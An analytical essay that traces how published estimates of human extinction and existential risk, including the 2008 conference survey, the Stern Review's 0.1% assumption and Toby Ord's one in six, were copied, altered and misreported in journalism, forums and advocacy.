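The forum author asked because, in conversations about the long-term future, they had been telling people that the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 10%, or 5–19%, and that it would be good to get it below 1%. The post names four sources for this, which are the 2008 survey, the Stern Review, the Vox article and a 2016 report on global catastrophic risks. But the Vox article cited the survey, and the 2016 report cited both the survey and Stern. Apart from Vox's unexplained 5%, the estimates therefore came from only the survey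 and the Stern Review, and Stern's figure was a modelling assumption. The author admitted that the best available answer to anyone who asked for evidence was "an informal survey circulated at an x-risk conference in 2008".

In the replies, one reader, an effective altruist for four years, was "thoroughly shocked" that knowledgeable people put the risk of extinction so high, and thought that everyone in the movement should logically work on nothing else. Another reader objected that this also depends on how much a donation can reduce the risk. Nobody in that exchange pointed out that the figures rested mainly on the survey the author had just called weak.

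Simon Beard, first author of the 2020 survey of methods, also replied. Cataloguing such estimates had left him feeling that it was sometimes best not to put numbers like these on risks. He repeated his complaint that commentators reduce a range to a single figure, and he also worried about double counting. For example, a pandemic might cause a nuclear-armed state to collapse, and its weapons might then fall into other hands. One researcher could count a resulting catastrophe under pandemics and another under nuclear war, so adding their figures would count it twice.

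### Catalogues that record the outcome and the horizon

Two later compilations tried to solve these problems by recording what each author had estimated. Beard and colleagues collected estimates in an appendix, which took up about a third of the earlier working paper. Aird's database followed in 2020, with separate columns for the estimator, the date, what was estimated and the estimate, along with notes on anything unclear. Aird warns that most of the estimates within each category "are not of exactly the same thing" and doubts that they are independent.

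The two compilations disagree in several places. Beard and colleagues wrote that the 2008 survey gave no time frame for its figures on particular causes. Aird thought this was a mistake, and the survey report supports Aird, since its first paragraph says the questions were about disasters before 2100. The compilations also differ on an estimate of 0.2% per year from a 2016 paper by Fergus Simpson. Beard and colleagues seemed to treat it as a probability of extinction, but Aird points out that Simpson's sentence refers to "global catastrophic risk", a looser term.

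Some entries cannot be classified. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of extinction in the next century at 3% or more, but its article also used phrases such as "permanently end civilization", and Aird could not be sure which outcome the figure referred to. The list of total risks also includes a 1993 calculation by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who gave a 5% probability to humanity either dying out within 5,100 years or lasting more than 7.8 million years. Part of that 5% is therefore the chance of very long survival, which is not a risk.

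Aird also recorded whether he had properly read each source, and he marked Leslie, Rees and Bostrom as ones he had not. He probably took their estimates from Beard and colleagues' appendix, which includes all three. His wording is accurate in each case, but these are the best-known early entries in the most careful public list of these figures, and few of its users will have gone back to the books.

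A long list does have advantages over a short one. The four authors Bostrom listed in 2006 all thought the risk was high, while Aird's database also includes the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate of a 1% existential risk this century. Readers of the whole list can see that informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more, which a single headline figure conceals. They can also more easily notice when someone has changed an outcome or dropped a date, because the original description is in the next column.

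One researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute told the forum author that the total risk had surprisingly little bearing on what to do. On this view, the case for reducing existential risk is much the same whether the risk is one in ten or far smaller, and it is more useful to know whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if the total is high, cheap measures to reduce it would save many people alive now, so even someone with no particular concern for future generations would have reason to support those measures. If the total is low, the commenter argued, the case depends much more on people who do not yet exist. The second argument seems stronger for public debate, where most of the audience cares mainly about people now living, and it makes accuracy about the outcome more important.

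Lists of estimates can mislead when someone treats the rows as measurements of the same quantity. One online copy of Aird's database converts eight of the estimates of total risk to a period of a century and averages them. The mean is 18.2%, close to the survey's 19% and Ord's one in six, so it appears to confirm them. But the eight include Rees's figure for the end of civilisation, which converts to 51%. Without it, the mean is about 13.5%. Bostrom's 25% does not affect the average because his row has a question mark in place of the number of years, so the spreadsheet returns an error.

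## 2006 to 2016: A modelling assumption becomes a car-crash comparison

The Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year, which Bostrom cited beside the 2008 conference survey, was originally an input to a calculation about climate policy. The economist Nicholas Stern and his team had to weigh the cost of cutting emissions now against the harm this would prevent over the following centuries. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's value is reduced for each year it is delayed.

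### Why Stern needed a chance of extinction

Economists commonly build the discount rate, r, from two parts:

r = δ + ηg

In the second part, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Stern set η at 1, so someone with twice as much to spend benefits half as much from an extra pound. The first part, δ, is the pure rate of time preference, which makes people's welfare count for less merely because they live later. If δ is 2% a year, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts about 13% as much as the same welfare today.

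Stern thought this was unfair to people not yet born. The only reason he accepted for favouring the present was that there might be nobody left to benefit later, so he set δ equal to an assumed yearly chance of extinction, 0.1%. Welfare a century away then keeps about 90% of its weight, which is the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy it. The assumption also keeps the benefits of a policy from adding up to infinity, as they can if δ is zero and the future has no end. At 0.1%, all future years together count for about as much as 1,000 years at full weight.

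In the forum thread *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, whose author was trying to trace the "5 to 19 percent" figure, Simon Beard explained why Stern might have settled on 0.1%. A higher δ weakens the case for climate spending, so by allowing generously for extinction, Stern could show that the case held up even on unfavourable terms. Beard thought that Stern had picked the highest figure that readers would not dismiss as alarmist. He also offered a more cynical explanation, that Stern only wanted to look as if he was making this concession. The 0.1% covered extinction from any cause and was, Beard wrote, "definitely not the probability of a climate-induced extinction".

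This is Beard's reading of Stern's motives, and Stern may have remembered them differently. But the number would be an odd forecast. Another commenter in the thread calculated that a constant risk of 0.1% a year gives civilisation less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, which is about how long agriculture has already existed. A forecaster would have to allow for the possibility that the risk will fall at some point, but this matters much less when weighing costs and benefits over the next century or two.

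About 0.8% of people in Britain die each year, so on Stern's assumption extinction would account for more than a tenth of expected deaths in the near future. Beard called this "not at all unreasonable", but the assumption was still a guess that Stern had made for another purpose.

### From "suggested" to "estimate"

Ten years later, five researchers used the 0.1% in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for policymakers arguing that governments should do more about the worst global dangers. The researchers worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a policy group linked to effective altruism. The Global Challenges Foundation published the report. It was mainly about threats that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population, as the popular science site IFLScience explained, rather than about extinction.

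Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, gives the fullest account of what happened to Stern's number in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). According to Sandman, the report's main text stated that the Stern Review "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year". He considered "suggested" technically accurate but misleading, because Stern's figure was purely hypothetical. Elsewhere, the report made clear that nobody could robustly estimate the yearly risk of extinction.

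They also gave a whole page to a two-sentence pull-quote. The first sentence repeated the word "suggested". The second called the assumption an estimate. It began "If this estimate is correct" and claimed that an extinction event was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person. At least one of them knew how to label such a number properly. Snyder-Beattie also co-wrote the pandemic paper that introduced its assumed probability with the words "for the purposes of this model".

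On 29 April 2016 The Atlantic published *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, Robinson Meyer's article about the report. Its subheading quoted the second sentence of the pull-quote but left out the opening words, "If this estimate is correct", and so presented a conditional comparison as a finding.

Meyer then wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" a 0.1% yearly risk, and that the Global Challenges Foundation "estimates" a 9.5% chance of extinction within a hundred years. The original text also introduced these figures as the risk from climate change or an accidental nuclear war, although Stern's allowance covered every possible cause. Meyer was more careful about the outcome, pointing out that Stern's number was for human extinction, while the foundation's report covered any event that killed more than 10% of people, so the risk of dying in some global cataclysm was probably higher.

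### Working out the comparison

Extinction kills everyone, so a person's chance of dying in it is the chance that it happens during their life. That can be compared with the chance of dying in a car crash, provided that both risks cover the same period. Meyer gave the American risk of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 per year and 1 in 120, or 0.83%, over a lifetime of about 78 years.

| Comparison | Extinction, on Stern's assumption | Car crash | Ratio |
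|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1% | 0.011% | 9.4 |
| A 78-year life for both | 7.5% | 0.83% | 9 |
| A century against a lifetime | 9.5% | 0.83% | 11.4 |
| The same, with Fortune's crash figure | 9.5% | 1.2% | 7.9 |
| The same, if the event kills one person in ten | 0.95% | 0.83% | 1.1 |

None of the American figures gives a ratio close to five. But the pull-quote was about "a typical person", and the world's roads are more dangerous than America's. Road accidents kill roughly 17 in every 100,000 people worldwide each year, while Stern's assumption implies 100 in every 100,000, a ratio of just under six. "More than five times" probably came from this comparison. Meyer changed "a typical person" to "the average American" but kept the five. Sandman, who got a ratio of ten from the American numbers, took the lower figure as a sign that the authors were trying hard not to exaggerate.

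### Fortune, Newser and others

The business magazine Fortune ran its version on 4 May. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, converted the lifetime crash risk of 1 in 120 to "1.2%", which is 1 in 83. This overstated the crash risk by nearly half and weakened the article's main comparison. In Geier's wording, Stern's team now "believe" there is a 0.1% chance of extinction each year.

Geier ended by advising readers to be safe in their cars but not to worry too much, since "We're all doomed anyway." Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the report, had by contrast told Meyer that societies can prepare for unlikely catastrophes, just as people wear seat belts even though any single journey will almost certainly end safely.

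Newser, a site that summarises other outlets' stories, changed the outcome being described. In *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash*, Harthorne (2016) described "human extinction events" as events that kill 10% or more of the population, and added that they had happened before. The Black Death did kill that many people, but it was not a human extinction event in any ordinary sense.

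Harthorne then applied Stern's 9.5% to these events and concluded that the reader was "nearly 12 times more likely" to die in one than in a car crash. But if an event kills only a tenth of humanity, each person has a one in ten chance of dying, so a 9.5% chance of such an event is a personal risk of 0.95%, only slightly higher than the crash risk. The chance of losing a tenth of humanity must be at least as high as the chance of extinction, but neither Stern nor the pull-quote gave a figure for it.

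*Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a summary that HughPickens.com posted on the technology news site Slashdot, attributed the 0.1% itself to the Global Challenges Foundation and described it as the yearly risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war. It did not mention the number's source, the Stern Review, so a sceptical reader would have had no reason to look there and find out what the number was for.

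The Daily Mail gave no probability. It warned in its headline, quoted in Skeptical Science's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that killer robots, asteroids or a pandemic "could wipe out humanity in the next five years". The report did discuss threats over the next five years, but to a tenth of humanity. Farquhar had also told Meyer that the events it described probably would not happen in any ten-year period.

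### The correction and its own mistake

Within days, a critic on Tumblr checked the Stern Review and, as Sandman recounts, showed that Stern had only postulated the 0.1% figure in a modelling exercise and had never offered it as an empirical estimate. The 2016 report's writers then published errata accepting the main point, conceding that they should have been clearer and linking to the critique. The two sides agreed about how the distortion had happened but still disagreed about how deliberate it was.

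The authors also persuaded The Atlantic to revise its article. The magazine explained in a note that the earlier version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". That described the error accurately, but it then misstated the assumption as "the .01 chance of human extinction per year". A chance of .01 is 1%, ten times Stern's figure, and would make extinction about 63% likely over a century. Sandman noticed the slip and thought it hardly mattered, which is fair, since few readers of the note would have done the conversion.

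### Copies that nobody corrected

The Atlantic changed its page, but a peak-oil news digest still carries the original opening. The blog Afflictor used the car-crash line as its headline, and a blog about Bible prophecy reprinted Harthorne's text the day after it appeared. Neither Newser's page nor Slashdot's has a correction. Geier's article was still online with its 1.2% figure in August 2026, ten years after the errata. The Global Challenges Foundation's web page for the report had no notice of the error in April 2026.

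An older version of Wikipedia's article on global catastrophic risk also included the comparison, directly below the table of results from the 2008 survey. It stated that the Foundation's report "estimates" that an average American is more than five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. This wording took the ratio from the report and the reference to an average American from Meyer.

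Some writers knew about the problem and repeated the number anyway. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, first reported the 9.5% without comment in *Eve of Destruction?*. A second article, *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016), told readers that the Oxford experts were "eating humble pie" and quoted the critic's jibe that the Future of Humanity Institute seemed "very confused re: the future of humanity". But it also presented the 0.1% and the 9.5% as the experts' calculations, and called the second figure "worth worrying about". Readers would learn that there had been a mistake in the calculations, when the arithmetic was fine and the problem was the number put into it.

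The philosophers Phil Torres and Peter Boghossian made a similar slip in Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*. They correctly called Stern's figure an "assumption" and wrote that the Stern Review "stipulates" it. But by the end of the article, they said "the best current estimates" suggested that death in an existential catastrophe was more likely than death in a car accident.

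Beard complained in the forum thread about commentators who cut a range down to "one simple figure". Stern's 0.1% was a single figure from the start, with no range to indicate its uncertainty. Readers could tell it was a modelling assumption only from the surrounding argument about discounting, which is much too long for a pull-quote.

The correction also had little news value. Sandman wrote his analysis as an email to Faye Flam, a journalist who was preparing an article on the affair for Bloomberg News. Her editors dropped the article on 17 May, less than three weeks after The Atlantic's story, because they thought readers had lost interest.

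### Does the case for precaution survive?

Sandman thought the mistake did little damage to the report's main argument. People take precautions against car crashes even though they know a crash is unlikely, so they could do the same for unlikely catastrophes. That reasoning requires only that the danger is not negligible, and Sandman believed most people already sense this without a statistic. He had also seen other models misread in the same way. In 2004 an economist at America's Centers for Disease Control put assumptions about a flu pandemic into a computer program, which produced a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations widely reported this as the agency's prediction of deaths from bird flu.

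He is right about precaution in general, but the report made headlines for its ranking. Claiming that extinction is a bigger danger to an American than driving requires a probability of extinction that is accurate to within a factor of about nine, and Stern's assumption is not that precise. The seat-belt analogy also has a weakness, because a seat belt is cheap and engineers know how well it works, while the cost and effect of measures against a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic are much harder to judge. Sandman acknowledged part of this when he listed the belief that nothing would help among the reasons people do so little about such dangers.

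Sandman's sharper criticism was that the authors and The Atlantic had relied on a statistic at all. He argued that people judge a risk to be serious because it upsets them, and that teaching them the numbers does "shockingly little good". Americans started wearing seat belts, he said, mostly to avoid a ticket or to set their children a good example. His evidence was four decades of consulting, and he had no experiment on this particular comparison. If he was right, even a valid estimate would have persuaded few of the people who read the headline. The published estimate was invalid, and it gave critics such as Cook a reason to doubt the whole field.

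## 2020: "One in six" in reviews, headlines and advocacy

Toby Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020 and explained his estimate much more fully than Bostrom had. In the first chapter, Ord put "the existential risk this century at around one in six". Nearly everyone who wrote about the book copied the number correctly, but they disagreed about what it was the probability of. Most also left out that Ord had already allowed for greater efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

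### What Ord estimated

The one in six estimate combines all three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord dates a catastrophe from when it becomes unavoidable. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the date depends on when humanity loses its potential, which could be long before anyone dies. If warming passed a point of no return in 2090 and civilisation collapsed for good in 2300, Ord would date the catastrophe to 2090.

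Ord's table of risks covers the next hundred years, but his first chapter refers to "this century", which had about 80 years left in 2020. If the yearly risk is constant, a one in six risk over a hundred years is equivalent to a risk of about 13.6% by 2100.

Ord's one in six is his best guess at what will happen, so it also allows for the efforts he expected people to make. He put the risk at about one in three if people went on mostly ignoring it, but thought it more likely that near misses and good arguments would prompt a response that roughly halved it. He thought a determined effort could remove nearly all of it.

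He preferred this version because "business as usual" is hard to define. It might mean holding effort at its present level or letting it grow at its present rate, and a plain best guess avoids that choice. Even so, he told Wiblin and colleagues that "maybe the headline figure should be one in three", since that is roughly how much risk people could eliminate.

The book's Table 6.1 divides the total among separate hazards:

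| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
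| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human ones) | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Nuclear war and climate change, probably the dangers most readers would think of first, together account for about 0.2 of the 17 percentage points, while AI accounts for ten. Ord described the AI estimate as the product of two judgements, a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future.

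Undark's review (2020) said the one-in-six total came from "adding up the various risks", but adding the rows gives about 19%. Multiplying the chances of escaping each hazard, as if they were independent, implies a total risk of about 17.8%, which is closer to one in six. The remaining gap is too small to matter in estimates this rough.

Ord warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For the total of one in six, that gives a range of about 6% to 50%. Aird, who compiled the database of estimates, found even this range surprisingly narrow. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he pointed out that estimates for the larger risks have more room to be too high than too low. One in six can't be ten times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%, but it could be ten or a hundred times too high.

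A commenter on Aird's post suggested that Ord had rounded many of his estimates to the nearest power of ten, which changes a number by a factor of at most about 3.2 (the square root of ten). That would explain the factor of three for nuclear war, which Ord put at one in 1,000, but not for engineered pandemics, which he put at one in 30, because that is not a power of ten.

Aird was also unsure what Ord's one in ten estimate for AI included. Ord wrote mainly about an AI system seizing control, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a slow drift into a future run by machines. If the estimate covers only an AI system seizing control, the total risk from AI should be higher than one in ten.

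### Why he gave numbers at all

Ord knew that readers might give the numbers too much weight and warned against treating them as precise or completely objective, but he thought words alone would mislead readers more. He argued that a phrase such as "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. Later in the book, he noted that some people take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in 50.

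The same phrase can also suggest that a danger is small enough to ignore, which is misleading when the stakes are very high. A 2% chance of losing humanity's whole future matters a great deal, even though a 2% chance of rain hardly does. Ord added that people need numbers to compare risks.

On the podcast he said it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about these dangers and describe them only in words. Even a one-in-a-million risk can be worth taking seriously, as when people wear seat belts because of a very small chance of dying on the way to the shops. So readers would want to know whether he meant a risk of that size or a far larger one. He did not claim that the book's evidence would compel anyone to accept his figures.

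*The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a personal blog post, answers that the honest range for an unprecedented long-term risk is probably about 1% to 99%, so "grave risk" may be as precise as anyone can be without misleading people. It also objects that a number implies somebody had the means to estimate the risk.

This objection is stronger against Ord's total than against his ranking. The total depends mostly on AI, engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of, for which there is very little evidence. But few people would call a nearby exploding star as dangerous as a bioweapon, and his table shows that difference more clearly than adjectives could.

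Ord's argument also addresses only misunderstandings about how likely the event was. The coverage suggests that he succeeded in preventing those, but the reviewers were vague about what the event was.

### How reviewers and interviewers reported it

*How close is humanity to destroying itself?* (Chivers, 2020), the review in the British magazine The Spectator, appeared in the week Ord's book was published. Chivers explained that Ord was concerned with risks that everyone will die, "or at least that our future will be irrevocably lessened", but by the end of the review he described the one in six as the chance that "we" won't survive. He also gave no period for the estimate. The nearest period mentioned in the text was "the next century or two", and one in six over two centuries would be only about 8.7% per century.

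Some of the simplification began with Ord himself. In *We're all playing Russian roulette*, an interview with Oxford University's alumni magazine, he said there was about a one-in-six chance "we don't get through the next hundred years" (Lofthouse, 2020). On its own, that sounds like extinction. Later in the interview he defined an existential threat as one that kills everybody or causes an unrecoverable collapse, but left out dystopia.

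Lofthouse also asked about Rees's one in two, and Ord distinguished it from his own figure more clearly than most writers have. Rees meant any collapse of civilisation, including one that people might recover from, while Ord meant only a permanent one. "We're estimating different things," Ord said, adding that Rees would probably put extinction below one in six. Lofthouse took this to mean that Ord thought the risk was greater than in 2003. Ord may well think so, but his answer compared two people's opinions and didn't address whether the risk had changed.

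Undark called Rees "slightly more pessimistic" than Ord, a comparison Ord had rejected. If the two estimates had been about the same thing, Rees's risk would have been three times as high as Ord's. Undark also restated Ord's estimate as an 83% chance that humanity survives the coming century. The arithmetic is right, but Ord's estimate includes permanent dystopias in which people would still be alive, so on his view the species' chance of survival must be at least 83% and is probably higher.

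The American news site AlterNet kept more of the definition. The headline of its *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* includes both "existential catastrophe" and "within 100 years", and the interviewer called the figure "very rough" in the text. The article also pointed out that disasters killing billions of people were probably much more likely than permanent ones.

The philosopher Theron Pummer, who reviewed Ord's book for an academic journal, listed all three forms of existential catastrophe. He was also the most explicit about the uncertainty, noting that a more sceptical way of handling such thin evidence might give one in 1,000 instead of one in six, which is far outside Ord's factor-of-three margin.

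| Account | What has a one-in-six chance | Period | Warning about precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers | "We" won't survive | None stated | "About" |
| Lofthouse | "We don't get through", in Ord's words | Next hundred years | "About" |
| AlterNet | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | "Very rough" |
| Undark | Humanity doesn't make it through | Next hundred years | None |
| Pummer's review of Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | Could be one in 1,000 |

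None of the five mentioned that Ord's estimate already allowed for a response to the risks. Lofthouse came closest, quoting Ord's hope that humanity might end the danger by "getting our act together". A reader would naturally think this could lower the risk from one in six, but Ord had already counted part of the improvement in that figure.

The Sunday Times wrote that there is a one-in-six chance "civilisation won't make it to the end of the century", a line the bookseller NHBS reproduces on its page for Ord's book. The book description on that page gives no probability. The publishers of Rees's book had changed the outcome from the end of civilisation to the end of the species, whereas with Ord's book a newspaper changed the outcome to the end of civilisation.

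That description does say that Ord "calculates the various risk levels", and two other summaries use similar words. The book-summary service getAbstract wrote that Ord "calculates humanity's odds" and finds a one-in-six chance that civilisation collapses. *How to avoid extinction* (Raines, 2020), from the London think tank Chatham House, presented the book as "one man's calculation of humanity's survival chances". "One man's" marks the estimate as personal, but "calculation" suggests a method that would give anyone the same answer. Scientific American had also used the verb "calculate" for Rees, who later said that nobody could really calculate such odds.

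The New York Review of Books compared Ord's estimate of "existential risk", about one in six, with the astronomer Carl Sagan's figure of 60% for extinction within a century, and called Ord's "much better". Ord's figure is lower, but it also covers outcomes besides extinction. The reviewer then assumed, "to simplify", that the risk stays at one in six in every future century, which means humanity can expect to last another six centuries. Halving the risk to one in twelve would double that to twelve centuries, and so double the expected value of the future.

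The reviewer wanted to show that Ord's way of valuing the future could require enormous sacrifices from people alive now. To make that argument, the reviewer used one in six as a modelling assumption, much like Stern's 0.1%, except that the reviewer labelled it clearly. Ord himself thinks people will either reduce the risk within a few centuries or destroy themselves, so he does not expect it to stay constant.

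### Advocacy and introductions

Ord had been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since it began. The organisation's episode text described humanity's long-term future as having "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century". That is accurate, because a future can be extinguished while people remain alive, but it's easy to misread. In an online bibliography, an AI-generated abstract of work by Wiblin and colleagues changes the wording to "a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century".

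The interviewers made the same change when they spoke to Ord. Robert Wiblin introduced the table of hazards as Ord's estimates of the chance of "human extinction". Ord replied that the one in six was the chance that humanity fails to get through the century "with our potential intact", whether because of extinction, irrevocable collapse or something similar. He corrected the outcome without saying so, much as Rees had often done.

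An article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, changed both the outcome and the condition in Ord's estimate. In *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, Anisa Lacey, an intern in NTI's development team, reported on a seminar Ord gave there. She wrote that he puts the risk of human extinction within a hundred years at one in six "if we don't move to reduce these threats". Ord's figure under that condition was one in three, and it was for existential catastrophe.

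*The Precipice book review*, a reader's review on the EA Forum, made nearly the opposite mistake about the condition attached to one in six. It also gives the outcome as extinction. It correctly reports one in three without further action, but describes one in six as "assuming radical collective action". Ord had assumed only the response he thought likely, and he believed radical action could remove most of the remaining risk.

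Effective altruists had particular reason to report Ord's estimate correctly. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a contest in criticising the movement's ideas, calls the book a "key text" in the community. When a writer on the EA Forum attributed to Ord a one-in-six risk of human extinction over the next century, a reader replied that the figure "refers to the chance of existential catastrophe, not human extinction", and added that existential catastrophe includes unrecoverable collapse. Readers who own the book can easily make such corrections, but only people who read the comments see them. In 2023 the headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* also replaced "existential catastrophe" with "extinction" for a general audience, although the article opened with Ord's term.

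Not every advocate led with the number. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, introduced its podcast with Ord by praising the book's "risk estimations" without giving any. Listeners first heard about how long humanity's future could be and about the near misses of the Cold War.

### Which changes raise the risk and which lower it

Replacing "existential catastrophe" with "extinction" overstates the risk of extinction, but it is hard to judge by how much. That depends mostly on AI, which accounts for more than half of the total risk. Ord described the danger from AI as people losing control of their future, which might kill everyone or might leave survivors with no say in what happens. If half of the total risk were extinction, for example, the chance of extinction would be about 8%.

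Leaving out the expected response usually makes the risk look smaller. A reader who assumes that one in six is the danger if nothing changes, as Lacey explicitly did, halves Ord's estimate for that case. The mistake also weakens NTI's argument for action, because it implies that a successful effort could remove at most a one-in-six risk, when Ord thought it could remove nearly one in three. One error in Lacey's sentence overstates the danger and the other understates it, but they don't cancel out, since one concerns the outcome and the other what people do about it.

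Writing that "civilisation" has a one-in-six chance of ending mainly changes which event the estimate describes. Ord's figure excludes every collapse that people recover from, so his probability for a collapse of any kind might well be higher than one in six. But the figure also includes dystopias in which civilisation continues, and leaving those out would lower the probability. Readers can't tell from the number alone which effect is larger.

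Dropping "very rough" or "about" doesn't move the estimate up or down, but it hides a wider range than any of the other changes produces. Ord's uncertainty is a factor of three, while his best guess and business as usual differ by a factor of two. Leaving out the condition is therefore arguably a smaller error than leaving out that the number is a guess.

Ord would probably not have minded a sceptic lowering one of his larger estimates, since he wrote that someone who put the risk from AI at one in 100 would still have to treat it as a global priority. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the size of the estimate matters more than this, because the book's central claim, about a short, uniquely dangerous period, depends on a high number. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries, but at one in 100 it would have a 90% chance,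 and there would be no particular hurry. Ord conceded something similar on the podcast, saying that with a 1% risk the dangerous period could go on for a very long time.

The same critic quotes Ord's advice to campaigners, "Don't exaggerate the risks". Ord gave this advice because people tend to dismiss talk of existential risk as hyperbole. He had also warned in his first chapter that treating the chance of a nuclear war as the chance of the end of humanity was "a large and needless exaggeration".

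Confusing extinction with existential catastrophe can mislead critics too. The *Critical review of The Precipice* correctly reports the one in six as a chance of existential catastrophe, but on engineered pandemics it mostly disputes the risk of extinction. If 7,000 survivors could continue the species, it argues, a pathogen would have to lead to the deaths of more than 99.9999% of people. This is a good reason to doubt that a pandemic would kill everyone, but a weaker reason to doubt Ord's one in 30, because that estimate also covers a pandemic that leaves millions alive but unable ever to rebuild.

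## 2003 to 2026: Russian roulette as an image of the risk

Several writers who covered *The Precipice* compared Ord's one in six to the odds in Russian roulette, where a player loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger with the gun to their own head. Rees had also used the comparison in his 2003 book, but almost certainly about the Cold War, not the century ahead.

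### Rees and the nuclear gamble

Lofthouse, who interviewed Ord for Oxford's alumni magazine in 2020, quoted Rees's verdict on Russian roulette. Rees wrote that, unless you place very little value on your life, it would be "an imprudent – indeed blazingly foolish – gamble to have taken". The words "to have taken" suggest that he was looking back at a gamble already over. Rees also called one chapter of the book "The doomsday clock: have we been lucky to survive this long?"

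Rees used the image again, more clearly, in October 2012, fifty years after the Cuban missile crisis, in a short comment for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock. He accepted that nuclear deterrence had worked, in a sense, but not that this made it wise. He argued that someone who plays Russian roulette "with one or two bullets in the barrel" will probably live, but that the prize would have to be astonishingly large to make playing sensible.

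Rees wrote that, during the Cold War, he would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions to prevent a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. He also quoted President Kennedy's estimate, at one stage of the Cuban missile crisis, that the odds of nuclear war were between one in three and even, which is equivalent to two or three bullets in a six-chambered revolver.

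Rees repeated the passage almost word for word in his Harvard lecture, excerpted in CSER's *Martin Rees comments in the New Statesman*. In the same lecture, he said he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out, so he was using Russian roulette to describe a disaster that most of the world's people might survive. His fifty-fifty estimate for the present century was a separate claim, equivalent to at least three bullets in a six-chamber revolver.

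### Hellman changes the revolver

Martin Hellman, the engineer who understated the probability of nuclear war to make his figure more credible, has used the comparison in several forms. In *Rethinking National Security*, he supposed that the risk of a third world war was only 1 in 500 each year. Over the roughly 80-year life of a child born today, he wrote, the total would be close to one in six, "the risk in Russian roulette". At a constant annual rate, the cumulative risk is 14.8%, or about one in seven, so the match is approximate. It also depends on the 1 in 500 figure, which Hellman introduced with "even if" and suspected was too optimistic.

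He also changed the number of chambers to match a different probability. Vice reported his 2008 estimate that children living near American missile silos had a 10% chance of being killed by a nuclear weapon, which he called a 10-chambered game of Russian roulette.

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) later changed how often someone pulls the trigger. He calculated that the world had been playing once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now playing once a year while the war lasted. With one bullet in six chambers, that would raise the yearly risk from about 1.2% to 16.7%. The lower figure is six times the 1 in 500 he had supposed earlier.

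Hellman and Ord both gave odds of one in six, but for very different events. Hellman's figure is the chance of a world war, while Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000 over a century. A yearly risk of 1 in 500 comes to about 18% over the same century. If both men were right, only about one such war in 180 would permanently destroy humanity's potential, which someone who had heard both comparisons could not infer from them.

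### "We're all playing"

Chivers wrote in his Spectator review that Ord estimates "about a one in six chance that we won't: Russian roulette". Pummer, reviewing Ord's book for an academic journal, wrote that humanity "cannot carry on playing Russian roulette". Both were summarising Ord's argument, so the image probably comes from the book.

The headline of Lofthouse's interview was "We're all playing Russian roulette". In the text, he gave Rees's verdict on the gamble and then added, "Yet that is what humanity is doing in 2020 argues Dr Ord". Rees's verdict was about a past nuclear stand-off, but Lofthouse applied it to every existential risk of the next hundred years. A reader would naturally conclude that Rees had been writing about the same danger as Ord.

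Ord also didn't say what humanity might win by taking the risk, though he mentioned that people play Russian roulette "for a wager". Rees had to consider the possible gain because he was asking whether deterrence had been worth the danger. If there is nothing to gain, the gamble looks merely stupid, and the obvious advice is to stop. For Ord's largest risks, that could mean giving up biotechnology and advanced AI, which might also cure diseases. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not arguing for people to become "Luddites", but wanted them to become wise enough to handle the power they already had.

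Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, similarly extended Rees's argument. In 2012 Rees had complained that people were "dragooned" into the Cold War gamble. Beard and Bronson wrote that political and technological forces had "dragooned" humanity into unacceptable gambles for over 75 years, and they included environmental breakdown and new technologies as well as nuclear weapons. Rees co-edited the book in which their chapter appeared.

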